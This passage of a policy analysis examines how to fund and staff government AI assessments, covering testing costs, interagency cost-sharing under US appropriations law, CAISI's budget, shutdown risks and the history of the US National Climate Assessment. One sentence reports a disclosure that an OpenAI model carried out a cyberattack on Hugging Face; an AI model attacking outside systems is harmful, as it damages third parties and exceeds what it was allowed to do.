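Paying everyone adds 10% to the yearly budget if 100 people work on an edition every two years, and 80% if 400 people work on one every year. In the second case, the producer would surely recruit fewer authors. The figure for 100 people is an upper estimate of the unpaid work the *International AI Safety Report* received, because some of its writers may have been paid.

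Twenty days is too few for anyone who leads a chapter. For its next report, the IPCC expects lead authors to attend four meetings and revise their chapters after two rounds of review, according to PreventionWeb's *Call for nominations*. If each meeting takes a working week, the meetings alone take 20 days. Raising the allowance to 60 days for 30 main writers would add $1.2 million per edition.

Limited money is probably best spent on paying the people who must deliver a whole chapter, while asking everyone else for only a few days. Unpaid work favours people whose employers will give them the time, which in AI is likely to mean large companies and well-funded research groups. A contract also gives the secretariat some leverage over authors who miss deadlines. There is still a reasonable case against paying, because many academics can count the work towards their jobs, federal employees already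 draw a salary, and a fee might attract people who want the money more than the task.

### Adding model tests

Some published prices for testing look small compared with a $10 million budget. The Hugging Face community article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects costs for running standard sets of tasks. These costs exclude the salaries of the people who design the tests and interpret the results.

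| Test | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, questions for general-purpose assistants | One agent, all tasks | Up to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench, 75 machine-learning competitions | One agent, one attempt at each | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench, replication of 20 research papers | One agent, including grading | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine sets of tasks, one run each | About $40,000 |

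One run is rarely enough, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The article cites a customer-service test on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating the whole leaderboard exercise eight times would raise its cost to about $320,000. The leaderboard's organisers paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

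The software around a model also affects the cost of an assessment. In one web-browsing test, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another built on GPT-5 cost $171 and got 42%. In a different study, costs varied 33-fold across set-ups on identical tasks. A tester who uses only a cheap set-up may underestimate what a model can do, but an expensive one isn't reliably better, so the tester needs more runs to compare them.

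The next budget adds testing to the synthesis, with the cost of PaperBench as the price of one run. Again, the quantities are assumptions.

| Yearly testing line | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | 30 people at $350,000 each, including overheads | $10.5 million |
| Computing and model use | 8 models, 10 sets of tasks, 8 runs each, $9,500 a run | $6.1 million |
| New tests | 4 new sets of tasks at $750,000 each | $3.0 million |
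| Outside specialists | Contracts in fields such as biology and chemistry | $2.0 million |
| Secure facilities | Isolated networks, controlled rooms and staff vetting | $2.0 million |
| **Testing total** | | **$23.6 million** |
| **With the $10 million synthesis** | | **$33.6 million** |

Salaries are the largest expense because testers compete for staff with the companies whose models they test, and because staff have to read the records of the test runs. The team has to be employed all year because developers decide when models arrive. CAISI's fiscal 2026 appropriation of up to $10 million would not cover salaries alone, while AISI's £66 million supports a far larger programme.

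The computing cost can change fastest because it is the product of four numbers. Testing 16 models instead of 8 doubles it to $12.2 million. With 8 models, running each test once instead of eight times cuts it to about $760,000. The saving of over $5 million will tempt anyone with a deficit, but assessors could then mistake a lucky run for a capability, or miss a dangerous capability that appears in one attempt out of five.

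Falling prices reduce the cost of assessments less than one might hope. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier says that a given capability quickly becomes cheaper to use once a leading model has it, but that models also perform better when the user spends more on running them. Assessing the newest capabilities requires paying for those larger runs. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps "on the order of millions of dollars per year", which is consistent with the computing line here.

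Testers also cannot easily save money by using fewer tasks. For older tests made up of separate questions, researchers have cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the article reports a reduction by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because every task involves a long series of actions.

New tests are expensive because people have to build them and often attempt them as well. The human comparison for RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks, used 71 attempts by experts. AISI's experience with "Zero Energy" suggests that old tests won't stay useful and that assessments will keep needing a budget line for new ones.

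Tests for biological and chemical risks need specialists and secure facilities, since the test material and the model's answers could be dangerous. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, issued a €9,080,000 tender for outside help in assessing such models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* puts the share for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at €1.8 million. These are contract totals, not yearly rates.

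A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won that part. One member, the biosecurity group SecureBio (2026), said it had already won a contract from CAISI for similar tests. If the same few suppliers serve both the US and the EU, a third government may have to wait or pay more.

Sharing results would save some of this money. The Hugging Face article points out that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same test, then publish only a final score that nobody else can build on. Assessors could ask for the full records in a common format and spend their budget on repeating the most important results. They would still need to run some tests independently, because otherwise their account of each model would depend on the developer's.

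### When the estimate is too low

A low estimate rarely stops an assessment, because people make up the difference with unpaid work. The first sign of a shortfall is usually a late chapter. In the sixth National Climate Assessment, the chapter leads were responsible for delivering drafts on time. They had to come from outside the federal government, and they were volunteers with other jobs. A secretariat can remind volunteers of a deadline but can't withhold pay if they miss it, and with too few staff it may not notice a delay until the draft is due.

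The lost time then comes out of the review. If a chapter arrives six weeks late for a four-month review and the publication date is fixed, reviewers have ten or eleven weeks, and the authors have to respond to their comments in whatever time is left. The report still lists distinguished reviewers, so readers can't easily tell that most of them saw only one chapter, or that the authors had no time to act on their comments. Publishing the number of reviewers and comments for each chapter would expose the problem.

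Dependence on a few people is harder to see from outside. A report may list 100 contributors while five of them write most of the text and repair the chapters others left unfinished. They may do this once out of enthusiasm, but if two of them decline the next edition, the producer has to replace several months of work that never appeared in the budget. To avoid this, the secretariat can ask contributors to record the days they work on the first edition and use the total to plan the second.

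NASA's plans for the climate office show that a budget can be far too small for the work described. Since the cancellation, NASA has forecast a replacement contract with much the same stated purpose but worth between $501,000 and $1 million, according to *United States Global Change Research Program III (USGCRP III) National Coordination Office* on the procurement tracker HigherGov. Even if the higher figure is for a single year, it would pay for four people at $250,000 each, down from 25.

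## Paying for an assessment from several agencies' budgets

An assessment that serves many agencies may not be a priority for any of them, even at ten million dollars a year, a small sum for a national government. Within one government, the legislature can give the assessment its own budget line, one agency can host it and pay for it, or the participating agencies can each contribute. The choice affects who can cut the funding and whether anyone outside the agencies would notice a cut.

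### Three ways to pay

A dedicated budget line is an amount that the legislature sets aside for the assessment by name. In the United States, the President can propose cutting it, but Congress decides, and both publish their figures. A committee that uses the report can therefore notice a proposed cut and object before it takes effect. Opponents can also find the line easily and need only one amendment to remove it.

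The executive still has some control over money after Congress approves it. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) notes that agencies must wait for the White House budget office to release funds, so they may not have access as soon as a bill is enacted. But the fiscal 2026 deal that covered NIST barred agencies from cutting more than 5% of the staff or funding behind a program without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Such a rule is easier to enforce for an assessment with its own budget line, because it is clear what the 5% is a percentage of.

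A host agency that pays for the assessment from its existing budget can start sooner, because it needs no new budget line and no agreement with other agencies. But the agency's head can also cut the assessment without a vote, by moving editors to another project or leaving a vacancy open. Staff will notice at once, but Congress and the public may not find out until the report is late and the money has been spent on something else.

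When several agencies contribute, the assessment depends less on any one agency's budget. Each agency also has a reason to supply data and reviewers, because it is helping to pay for the result. However, any of them can withhold its payment, and the host has to collect the money again every year. The host will be the first to notice a missing payment, and the other agencies will find out when the host asks them to make up the difference. Congress probably won't notice, because a few hundred thousand dollars is too little to show up in a large department's budget.

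### Why a $4 billion crosscut is not a fund

The US climate programme reported about $4 billion in spending for fiscal 2023, the last year with a published figure, according to the Congressional Research Service. The programme could not use any of this money for its National Climate Assessment. Congress gave the money directly to NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the other member agencies, mostly for their own research, and the programme had no authority over their budgets. It compiled the agencies' figures and reported them to Congress.

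The programme's coordination office had a budget of $8.1 million in fiscal 2020, about 0.3% of the crosscut. Although the crosscut totals billions of dollars, the programme cannot easily spare a few million for a report, because the money has to come from agencies that agree to give it up and have usually planned to spend it on something else.

Agencies also decide for themselves what to count. The climate crosscut leaves out satellites and other observing systems, and the Defense Department, although a member, has not recently reported any spending. In the Research Service's table, which is in 2023 dollars, the NSF's figure rises from $267 million in fiscal 2020 to $709 million in 2021, and the Interior Department's rises from $41 million to $222 million. The table gives no reason for these increases, which may reflect new spending, a broader view of what belongs in the crosscut, or both.

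This makes a crosscut a poor basis for dividing a bill. If the climate agencies had shared a $10 million cost in proportion to their reported spending, the NSF's share would have risen from $1.0 million to $1.9 million in one year, while NASA's would have fallen from $6.0 million to $4.7 million, even though NASA reported spending more than before. An agency also has a reason to report less spending if it expects a bill based on its crosscut figure.

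An AI crosscut would probably be even less reliable. A department may buy software with AI features as part of a payroll system or a weapons programme, and two departments could reasonably classify the same purchase differently. The amount Congress appropriated for named AI programmes covers less spending, but agencies can't change it by relabelling their spending.

Agencies can also take part in a shared programme without paying for it. GAO reviewed four multi-agency research initiatives, which had combined funding of roughly $14 billion in fiscal 2020, and found that not all participating agencies contribute funding. One of the four, the federal networking and information technology initiative (NITRD), includes work on AI and has more than 60 participating agencies. An agency with no research money of its own can still send someone to meetings because the subject affects its work. An AI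 assessment therefore needs a list of the agencies that will pay for it as well as a list of members.

### What US law allows agencies to pool

Section 708 of the general provisions that accompany the yearly spending bills restricts how agencies can share the cost of an assessment. The wording proposed for fiscal 2025, printed in GovInfo's *General Provisions Government-Wide*, bars interagency financing of boards, commissions, councils, committees and "similar groups" unless the group has "prior and specific statutory approval" to receive money from more than one agency. The bar applies to money from "this or any other Act", so an agency cannot avoid it by drawing on a different appropriation. In its proposed provisions for fiscal 2027, the White House (2026) still treats section 708 as the general rule, with exceptions made in other provisions.

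The restriction dates from 1968, when Congress used two spending acts for fiscal 1969 to limit the authority an earlier law had given agencies to finance joint groups. GAO's *B-219742*, a legal decision that recounts this history, mentions that agency spokesmen objected to one of the acts because it seemed to outlaw financing any interagency operation. The other act required "congressional approval" of the method of payment, which a committee's consent might have satisfied. The modern text requires "statutory approval", which means Congress must pass a law.

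GAO reads the rule strictly. The same decision, *B-219742* (1987), found that the Federal Executive Boards, which bring together the heads of federal offices in a city or region, had no statutory approval for interagency financing. The statutory wording proposed for fiscal 2025 solves this problem in a few words by naming the boards as an exception.

Section 708 concerns interagency financing, so an agency that hosts an AI assessment and pays the whole cost from its own appropriation should not need the special approval. It still needs a good argument that the work serves its own purposes. The 1987 decision refers to an agency with a "primary interest in the success of the interagency venture", and the official who had asked for GAO's opinion was unsure which agencies fit that description. NIST could make that argument about AI testing more easily than the Transportation Department could.

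If several agencies do pay for an assessment, an existing exception may cover them. The most useful one is for the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body through which agencies coordinate research. Section 719 of the fiscal 2025 proposal would let agencies jointly fund "specific projects, workshops, studies, and similar efforts" that carry out the council's purposes and benefit more than one agency. It would also require the White House budget office to report on the council's budget and resources to the appropriations committees and one science committee in each chamber within 90 days of enactment.

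A single AI assessment commissioned by the council would fit the word "studies" well. A permanent secretariat is a less certain fit, because its work continues between editions and is harder to describe as a specific project. The exception is also insecure, because Congress has to include it again in each yearly act and a President can revoke the executive order that set up the council. The climate programme operated under this same council.

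The White House could not easily pay either, because the illustrative assessment would cost more than the entire budget of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, which oversaw the climate programme. The office had $8.0 million in fiscal 2026, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026), and the request for 2027 was the same.

The section numbers of these provisions change, so anyone relying on one should check the current text. For example, an exception for emergency telecommunications was section 711 in the fiscal 2025 proposal and section 710 in the fiscal 2027 proposal.

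Other exceptions show how Congress can permit pooling and still control it. The fiscal 2025 proposal lets members of a federal accounting board pay "an appropriate share" of its administrative costs, without defining the share. Another provision lets agencies send money to the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, for projects that benefit the whole government. The budget office must approve the transfers, which are capped at $15 million for one group of activities and $17 million for another. Congress must receive a detailed spending plan and 15 days' notice before any money moves. The General Services Administration then has an extra year to commit the money.

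Agencies can also buy work from one another under the Economy Act. For example, the Department of Homeland Security could pay CAISI to test how well a model could help attack a power grid, and receive the results. A yearly payment towards an interagency council's running costs would be harder to defend as a purchase, because the payer gets nothing distinct in return. Lawyers would then have to ask whether the agencies were using the order to get around section 708. Such orders can safely fund a few of an assessment's chapters or tests, but probably not its secretariat.

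A clause in the assessment's own statute would be more secure. US law already has a useful model in a chapter on technology and innovation. Civic Source's *Section 3708* authorizes other departments and agencies to "participate in, contribute to, and serve as resources for" certain research centers, and authorizes the Commerce Secretary and the NSF to receive money and other help from those agencies. Both authorizations are necessary, because permission for one agency to receive money does not clearly permit another to give it.

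Applied to an AI assessment, the statute would need to do the following:

1. Name the body that produces the assessment and state that it may receive financial support from more than one agency.
2. Authorize the listed agencies to contribute from their existing appropriations, in cash or by lending staff.
3. Authorize the host to receive the money and spend it on the secretariat as well as on individual studies.
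4. Keep contributions available for at least two years, so that money paid in a drafting year can cover the editing.
5. Say who sets the shares, and require a yearly table of what each agency owed and paid.

The first three items make pooling lawful and the others make it practical, but none forces an agency to pay. Under the model clause, agencies "are authorized" to contribute, which leaves the decision to them. Congress could write "shall" instead, but an agency whose appropriation had just fallen would then have to cut something else to pay for the report. Publishing a table of unpaid shares would put milder pressure on agencies and give Congress the information it usually lacks about small contributions.

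### Dividing $10 million among six agencies

Suppose six agencies, with AI budgets of $400 million, $250 million, $150 million, $100 million, $60 million and $40 million, agree to pay for the $10 million assessment. They could split the cost equally, in proportion to their AI budgets, or half equally and half in proportion. The table shows what each agency would pay under each formula, and what the other five would pay if the agency with the largest AI budget left and they covered its share under the same formula. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

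| Agency | AI budget | Equal | Proportional | Half and half | Equal, without A | Proportional, without A | Half and half, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1.67 | 4.00 | 2.83 | – | – | – |
| B | 250 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 4.17 | 3.08 |
| C | 150 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| D | 100 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| E | 60 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
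| F | 40 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **10.00** | **10.00** | **10.00** | **10.00** | **10.00** | **10.00** |

Proportional shares look fairest, since every agency pays 1% of its AI budget, but they make the assessment depend heavily on agency A. If A leaves, either the assessment loses $4 million or every other agency has to pay two thirds more. Paying two thirds more would raise agency B's bill from $2.5 million to $4.17 million, which is more than A was paying, and B may well leave too.

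If nobody replaces A's money, $6 million remains. The secretariat in the illustrative budget costs $4.5 million, which leaves $1.5 million for review, editing, data, meetings and the lead writers. Those items and the reserve would normally receive $5.5 million in total. The assessment would still have a secretariat and a timetable, but not enough money to produce a properly reviewed report.

Under equal shares, the assessment would lose only $1.67 million if A left, and the others could replace it by paying 20% more. But equal shares weigh more heavily on small agencies. Agency F would have to spend over 4% of its AI budget on the report, while A would spend 0.4%. Small agencies would therefore have a strong reason to leave. If E and F both left, the assessment would lose $3.33 million, compared with $1 million under proportional shares.

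The half-and-half formula reduces the worst case. The assessment loses $2.83 million if A leaves and $2.17 million if E and F both leave. If A leaves, the remaining agencies' bills rise by 29% to 48%, which is still a lot to ask in the middle of a budget year. F pays 2.6% of its AI budget from the start, so it may also want a lower minimum share.

The half-and-half formula seems the best starting point if the agencies differ this much in size. The agencies could base their shares on average appropriations over three years, so that one unusual budget has less effect on everyone's bill. Requiring an agency to give a year's notice before it leaves would give the others time to ask Congress for more money.

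Keeping the secretariat out of the pool would help even more. If the host paid the secretariat's $4.5 million from a dedicated budget line, the agencies would share only $5.5 million. Losing A's contribution would then cost $2.2 million under proportional shares or about $1.56 million under the half-and-half formula. The secretariat could also keep its staff while the agencies argued about the rest. However, the dedicated line would be an obvious target for an administration that wanted to end the assessment.

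### How CAISI gets its money

CAISI depends on its host agency, NIST, for funding. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million to expand the center, MeriTalk reports. Congress also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities. The words "up to" limited the center's share without guaranteeing the full amount. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million, the same as in the previous two fiscal years.

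The fiscal 2027 request would give the center $28.0 million and lists its current budget as $11.0 million. That is $1 million more than the appropriation, and Gates and Szakal do not explain the difference. Their slides show that the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. If CAISI's $28.0 million comes out of the $729.2 million, funding for the rest of the laboratories would fall by about $132 million, or 16%. That could make it harder for the center to borrow a chemist or a computer scientist from another part of NIST.

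NIST's laboratory funding fell by $13.3 million between fiscal 2025 and 2026, even though its overall budget grew from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million. Of the 2026 total, $663.2 million was for projects that members of Congress had selected, many of them outside NIST. Someone judging whether a host can afford an assessment therefore needs to look at the account that pays the staff rather than the host's total budget.

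Jay Obernolte thinks the $20 million a year in his House bill is too little. In committee he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. At a hearing in July, Obernolte said the true figure would be closer to $100 million a year.

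Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the same hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted the center to recruit testing experts for limited terms, since private companies can pay them far more. FedScoop reports that the hearing took place the same week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, and that Obernolte used the incident to argue that the center's work was urgent.

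An authorization of $100 million would be nearly twice what NIST received for all its AI research in 2026. If appropriators provided the full amount without enlarging the laboratory account, the other programmes in the account would lose $89 million. An increase that large would almost certainly need its own budget line, or at least new money for the account.

Congress had enacted none of the twelve fiscal 2027 spending bills by the beginning of December 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*, so no figure for that year had become law. The House committee had proposed $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, slightly less than the administration wanted. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole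 and gives no separate amount for CAISI.

Another stopgap funding bill appeared inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The White House proposed that it run until 31 March, but Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, wanted it to end in February. Either date would leave the decision to the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers and could reopen the funding levels and the conditions attached to them.

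### Fixed deadlines and late money

A continuing resolution does not change a report's due date, but it limits what the producer can do in the meantime. Mondaq explains that agencies may slow hiring, travel, contracts and other long-term commitments because they do not know what they will receive for the full year. This can push an assessment's author meeting from November to March and delay the secretariat's editing contract.

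CAISI would struggle to use a budget increase that arrived midway through the fiscal year. The stopgap in force at the beginning of December covers the first 72 days of the fiscal year, to 11 December. At a yearly rate of $11.0 million, the center could spend about $2.2 million in that period, compared with $5.5 million if it already had the requested $28.0 million. If the stopgap then continued to 31 March and Congress granted the full request the next day, CAISI would have spent about $5.5 million in the first half of the year and would have $22.5 million for the second, roughly four times as much. It could commit some of that quickly through contracts, but it could not recruit and vet dozens of specialists in time to use the rest well.

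A full-year continuing resolution would remove the uncertainty, but without a specific exception, CAISI's increase would not take effect until fiscal 2028. A producer whose mandate had just grown would have to do the additional work with the previous year's money.

A shutdown is worse because the work may stop completely. When funding lapses, agencies keep only the employees whose work the law allows to continue, and writing a report would probably not qualify. Contractors with money already committed may carry on, but there may be nobody available to approve a change or pay an invoice.

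The government shut down for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. A four-month review starting on 1 October would have lost more than a third of its time. Outside reviewers could have kept reading, but federal staff could not have answered their questions or revised the draft.

The choice of host agency also affects whether an assessment can continue during a shutdown. The Department of Homeland Security shut down again for 76 days, from 14 February to 30 April 2026. Counting both shutdowns, it had no regular funding for at least 119 of the 212 days from the start of October to the end of April. Congress had already funded NIST under a different bill, so an assessment hosted there could have continued through the second shutdown. One hosted at Homeland Security, which must report on catastrophic risks,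 would probably have stopped.

A pooled fund depends on several spending bills at once. If the six agencies paying into it are funded by four different bills, their contributions may arrive months apart. The host could have NIST's share in January and still be waiting for Homeland Security's in May. It would then have to delay some of the work or, if the law allowed, cover the early costs from its own budget.

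Money that remains available for more than one year offers the best protection against a funding lapse, because activities with such funds can continue. The producer could hold enough to pay the secretariat for three months, or about $1.1 million in the illustrative budget. The statute could also extend the deadline by the number of days the host was without funding, and require the host to publish the new date. The extension should apply only to a complete lapse, because continuing resolutions are now so common that extending the deadline for them too would make it meaningless.

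A cheaper remedy is to make the report due in August or September. The three shutdowns in fiscal 2026 all fell between October and April, and Congress has usually settled the year's funding by summer, when the final review and editing would take place. With a December deadline, the most expensive months fall when the producer is least sure of its money.

### Several governments, one committee

Several governments within the United Kingdom jointly fund the Climate Change Committee, whose advice ministers must consider before each national climate risk report. These governments also receive the committee's advice. Each can decide its own contribution and answers to its own legislature, so a withdrawal could be more visible than in Washington, where a missing payment from one agency may concern only a few budget officials.

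As with the six agencies, if one government pays much more than the others and then withdraws, the rest may be unable to replace its share, even if they value the advice. A joint AI assessment funded this way would therefore need an agreed minimum budget, a notice period for withdrawal and a formula for dividing the cost. It should also give each paying government something its legislature would miss, such as a chapter on the risks to its hospitals, schools or power supply.

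## When the mandate stands but the money or staff go

The US National Climate Assessment is the best test so far of how well a legal mandate protects a report that the people in charge don't want. The mandate has stayed the same under six presidents, but officials have missed its deadlines by years and, in 2025, stopped work on the assessment altogether.

### Five editions in 33 years

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires a report to the President and Congress "not less frequently than every 4 years". Five former leaders of the climate programme describe its terms in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders on proposal to revise the Fifth* (2026). Each report must interpret the findings of federal research on global change and discuss their uncertainties. It must also analyse the effects of global change on areas such as farming, energy and health, and project major trends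 over the next 25 to 100 years.

The Act gives this job to an interagency council and one of its committees, so no single official has to answer for a late report. President Clinton later disbanded the committee in a reorganisation, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a White House subcommittee took over the work.

| Edition | Published | Gap | President at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
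| First | 2000 | 10 years after the Act | Clinton |
| Second | 2009 | 9 years | Obama |
| Third | 2014 | 5 years | Obama |
| Fourth | 2017 (climate science) and 2018 (impacts) | 3 and 4 years | Trump |
| Fifth | 2023 | 5 years after the 2018 volume | Biden |

With a report due every four years from November 1990, the programme should have published eight by November 2022. It had published four, and only the fourth came out close to schedule. The Los Angeles Times is therefore mistaken in reporting that the assessments have come out every four years since 1990.

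A lack of research money does not seem to explain the nine-year gap between the first two editions. Agencies reported spending $2.3 billion on global change research in fiscal 2000 and $2.7 billion in fiscal 2010, in 2023 dollars. George W. Bush was president for most of the gap. The Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, says officials systematically removed references to the first edition from the programme's plans and annual reports.

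The first Trump administration was critical of the assessments but published the fourth edition. It released the second volume on the day after Thanksgiving in 2018, when few Americans follow the news. The report was complete by then, and suppressing it would probably have been harder than never commissioning one.

### How three environmental groups forced a report

The second edition was due in November 2004. GAO reported in April 2005 that the deadline had passed, but it could not make anyone write the edition. In 2006 the Center for Biological Diversity, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth sued William Brennan, the programme's acting director, along with the White House science office and its director. Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in their favour on 21 August 2007 (*Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan*). The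 Congressional Research Service dates the ruling to 2005, the year of GAO's report.

Nobody disputed that the last assessment had gone to Congress in November 2000. Officials had also failed to revise a research plan that the same Act requires every three years. The government argued that it had discretion over how and when to comply, but the judge found that Congress had given it none over timing.

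Showing that private groups could enforce the duty at all was harder. The Act has no clause allowing citizens to sue. The assessment goes only to the President and Congress, so the court found that the groups had no legal right to the information in it. They had a stronger claim to the research plan, because the Act requires officials to publish a summary of it and take public comments for at least 60 days. Officials had denied them the chance to comment by not revising the plan.

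The judge reasoned that public comments help shape the plan, the plan guides the research, and the assessment reports the findings. Without a say in the plan, the groups had therefore also lost an indirect say in the assessment. Some of their members had something concrete at stake, such as a professor's research on coral reefs, and the court decided this was enough.

Another court would not have to accept such a long chain of reasoning. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court stressed that a plaintiff can't sue merely because officials skipped a required procedure, but must also show harm to a concrete interest. The two bills that would write CAISI into law would give a plaintiff even less to rely on, because they send the report to congressional committees and don't require the government to publish it.

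The programme's guidelines provided for at least 45 days of public comment on the second draft of a report, but the court could not enforce this because officials had never adopted the guidelines as binding rules. An AI testing office's published commitments on review or openness could be unenforceable for the same reason.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the government to publish a summary of the research plan by 1 March 2008 and to produce the assessment by 31 May. In a separate judgment, it kept jurisdiction over the case to enforce the order.

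The White House said it was pleased that the court had accepted its way of complying and that the deadlines fitted its existing plans. The groups' lawyer, Brendan Cummings, accused the White House of trying to spin "a complete legal defeat". Cummings was right that the court had found the government in breach over both documents. But the deadline for the assessment was five months later than the government's own target, and the judge did not specify what form the assessment should take. Officials had planned 21 separate reports, and the groups had not specifically asked the judge to order a single report instead.

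The government released the *Scientific Assessment of the Effects of Global Change on the United States* two days before the deadline, Milius reported in *Science News*. Gardner, in *Climate assessment forced by court order*, described it as a synthesis of previous reports. The programme kept the reviewers' comments confidential, according to its web page for the assessment. The Congressional Research Service does not count it among the five National Climate Assessments, the second of which came out a year later under a new president.

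The lawsuit therefore produced a report three and a half years after the deadline, in a form that the administration had largely chosen. The court could not have demanded a better one, because earlier appeals court rulings leave Congress to decide whether a report it has received is adequate. The judge distinguished those rulings from this case, in which the groups could sue because there was no report.

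### The contract, the authors and the website

At the start of 2025 the climate programme was working on two large assessments. The sixth National Climate Assessment was required by a statute. The National Nature Assessment, a new study of land, water and wildlife, was based on a 2022 executive order. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and work on the nature study reportedly stopped just as a draft was nearing public comment. The climate assessment lasted about eleven weeks longer.

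In April NASA cancelled its contract with ICF, the consulting firm that staffed the coordination office. About two dozen people lost the funding for their jobs, according to Eos (2025), the American Geophysical Union's news magazine. Because nearly all the office's staff were contractors, the assessment lost both its money and its secretariat. As the host agency, NASA could cancel the contract without a vote in Congress, even though 15 agencies and departments took part in the programme.

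On 28 April the administration dismissed the roughly 400 volunteer authors by email, telling them that the report's scope was being re-evaluated and that they might be able to contribute later. Idaho Learning News' *Fired by President Trump, 175 Climate Scientists Published the Report Anyway* (2026) says the White House did not answer NPR's questions about why. The authors were unpaid, so dismissing them can have saved very little money. Jesse Keenan of Tulane University, who was writing part of the report, called the dismissal "as close as it gets to a termination of the assessment".

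The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *National Climate Assessments Removed from Federal Websites* (2025) records that the earlier editions had also disappeared from federal websites by 30 June. The administration had said NASA would host them, but searches of NASA's sites did not find them. Climate.us, a site set up by former staff of the government's climate website, now links to a copy of the fifth edition.

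### A revival without the authors

The White House confirmed on 9 July 2026 that it would bring the programme back. Its new director is Matthew Wielicki, a geologist who left the University of Alabama in 2023 and has criticised what he calls "climate alarmism". According to S&P Global (2026), the White House said the programme had served "political agendas instead of sound science" and would now fulfil its legal mandate. This suggests the Act still had some force. Nobody had a comparable duty to revive the National Nature Assessment.

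The complaint about politics has a little support outside the administration. S&P Global reports that some scientists found occasional policy-driven language in an assessment under President Biden, though they considered it rigorous overall. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called Wielicki an honest scientist who follows the data. *White House appoints climate science critic to lead key climate program*, by Spring and Waldvogel, reports that Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University, called him unqualified and said he repeats debunked claims. The Act's clause on the assessment sets no qualifications for whoever runs it, so a court would have little basis for deciding whether Wright or Hayhoe is right.

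Work on the sixth edition had still not resumed when the White House announced the revival. The fifth came out on 14 November 2023, so the sixth is due by November 2027. Even before the cancellation, the programme had planned to publish a few months late, in early 2028. It had begun work in 2024, so it expected to need more than three years. As of December 2026, eleven months remain before the deadline, and the replacement contract NASA has forecast would pay for about four people.

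A full edition with the usual rounds of review is hardly possible in that time. The government published a short synthesis in 2008 and could do so again, with authors whom Wielicki had chosen. It would be difficult to challenge the synthesis in court for being too thin, because courts leave that judgement to Congress.

### Rewriting an edition already in print

The programme has also proposed to amend the fifth edition's treatment of its highest-emission scenario, RCP8.5, which is named for the 8.5 watts of heating per square metre that greenhouse gases would add by 2100. In the amendment, the programme would call such scenarios implausible and "not policy relevant", and tell agencies not to use them in authoritative federal work. The proposal was public by 21 August 2026, when Rotter (2026) wrote about it in *NOAA Proposes Amending the Fifth National Climate Assessment (NCA5)*, on a blog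 sceptical of mainstream climate science.

Officials based the proposal on a May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which tells agencies not to rely on "highly unlikely or overly precautionary assumptions" in their decisions. The officials think the fifth edition presents the effects of implausible emissions as an ordinary future to plan for.

Kopp (2026), who criticises the amendment in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, agrees that RCP8.5 is unlikely. The projections he cites give a median radiative forcing of 5.1 watts per square metre in 2100 and a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5. But he points out that the fifth edition already labels this scenario "Very High" and includes a separate "Intermediate" one.

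Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, also argues that an unlikely scenario can be useful. When scientists run models with very high emissions, more of the models reach 4°C of warming within the simulated period, so scientists get more evidence about what such a world would be like. One forecast based on current policies and technology gives a 5% chance of more than 3.9°C by 2100. Engineers who design flood defences likewise plan for events they do not expect.

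Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) point out in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that the proposal adds no caveat about the lowest-emission scenario. Kopp considers that scenario even less likely than RCP8.5. Someone who only wanted to correct the report's account of what is plausible would presumably have flagged both ends of the range.

Critics also object to the procedure. Carlos Martinez of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Los Angeles Times that revising a finished report was unprecedented and that nobody had consulted its authors. Experts quoted in Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government’s plan to amend the Fifth National* (2026) question whether the proposal follows the rules for "highly influential" assessments. Kopp wants the programme to withdraw the proposal and address the newer research in the sixth edition, with full peer review.

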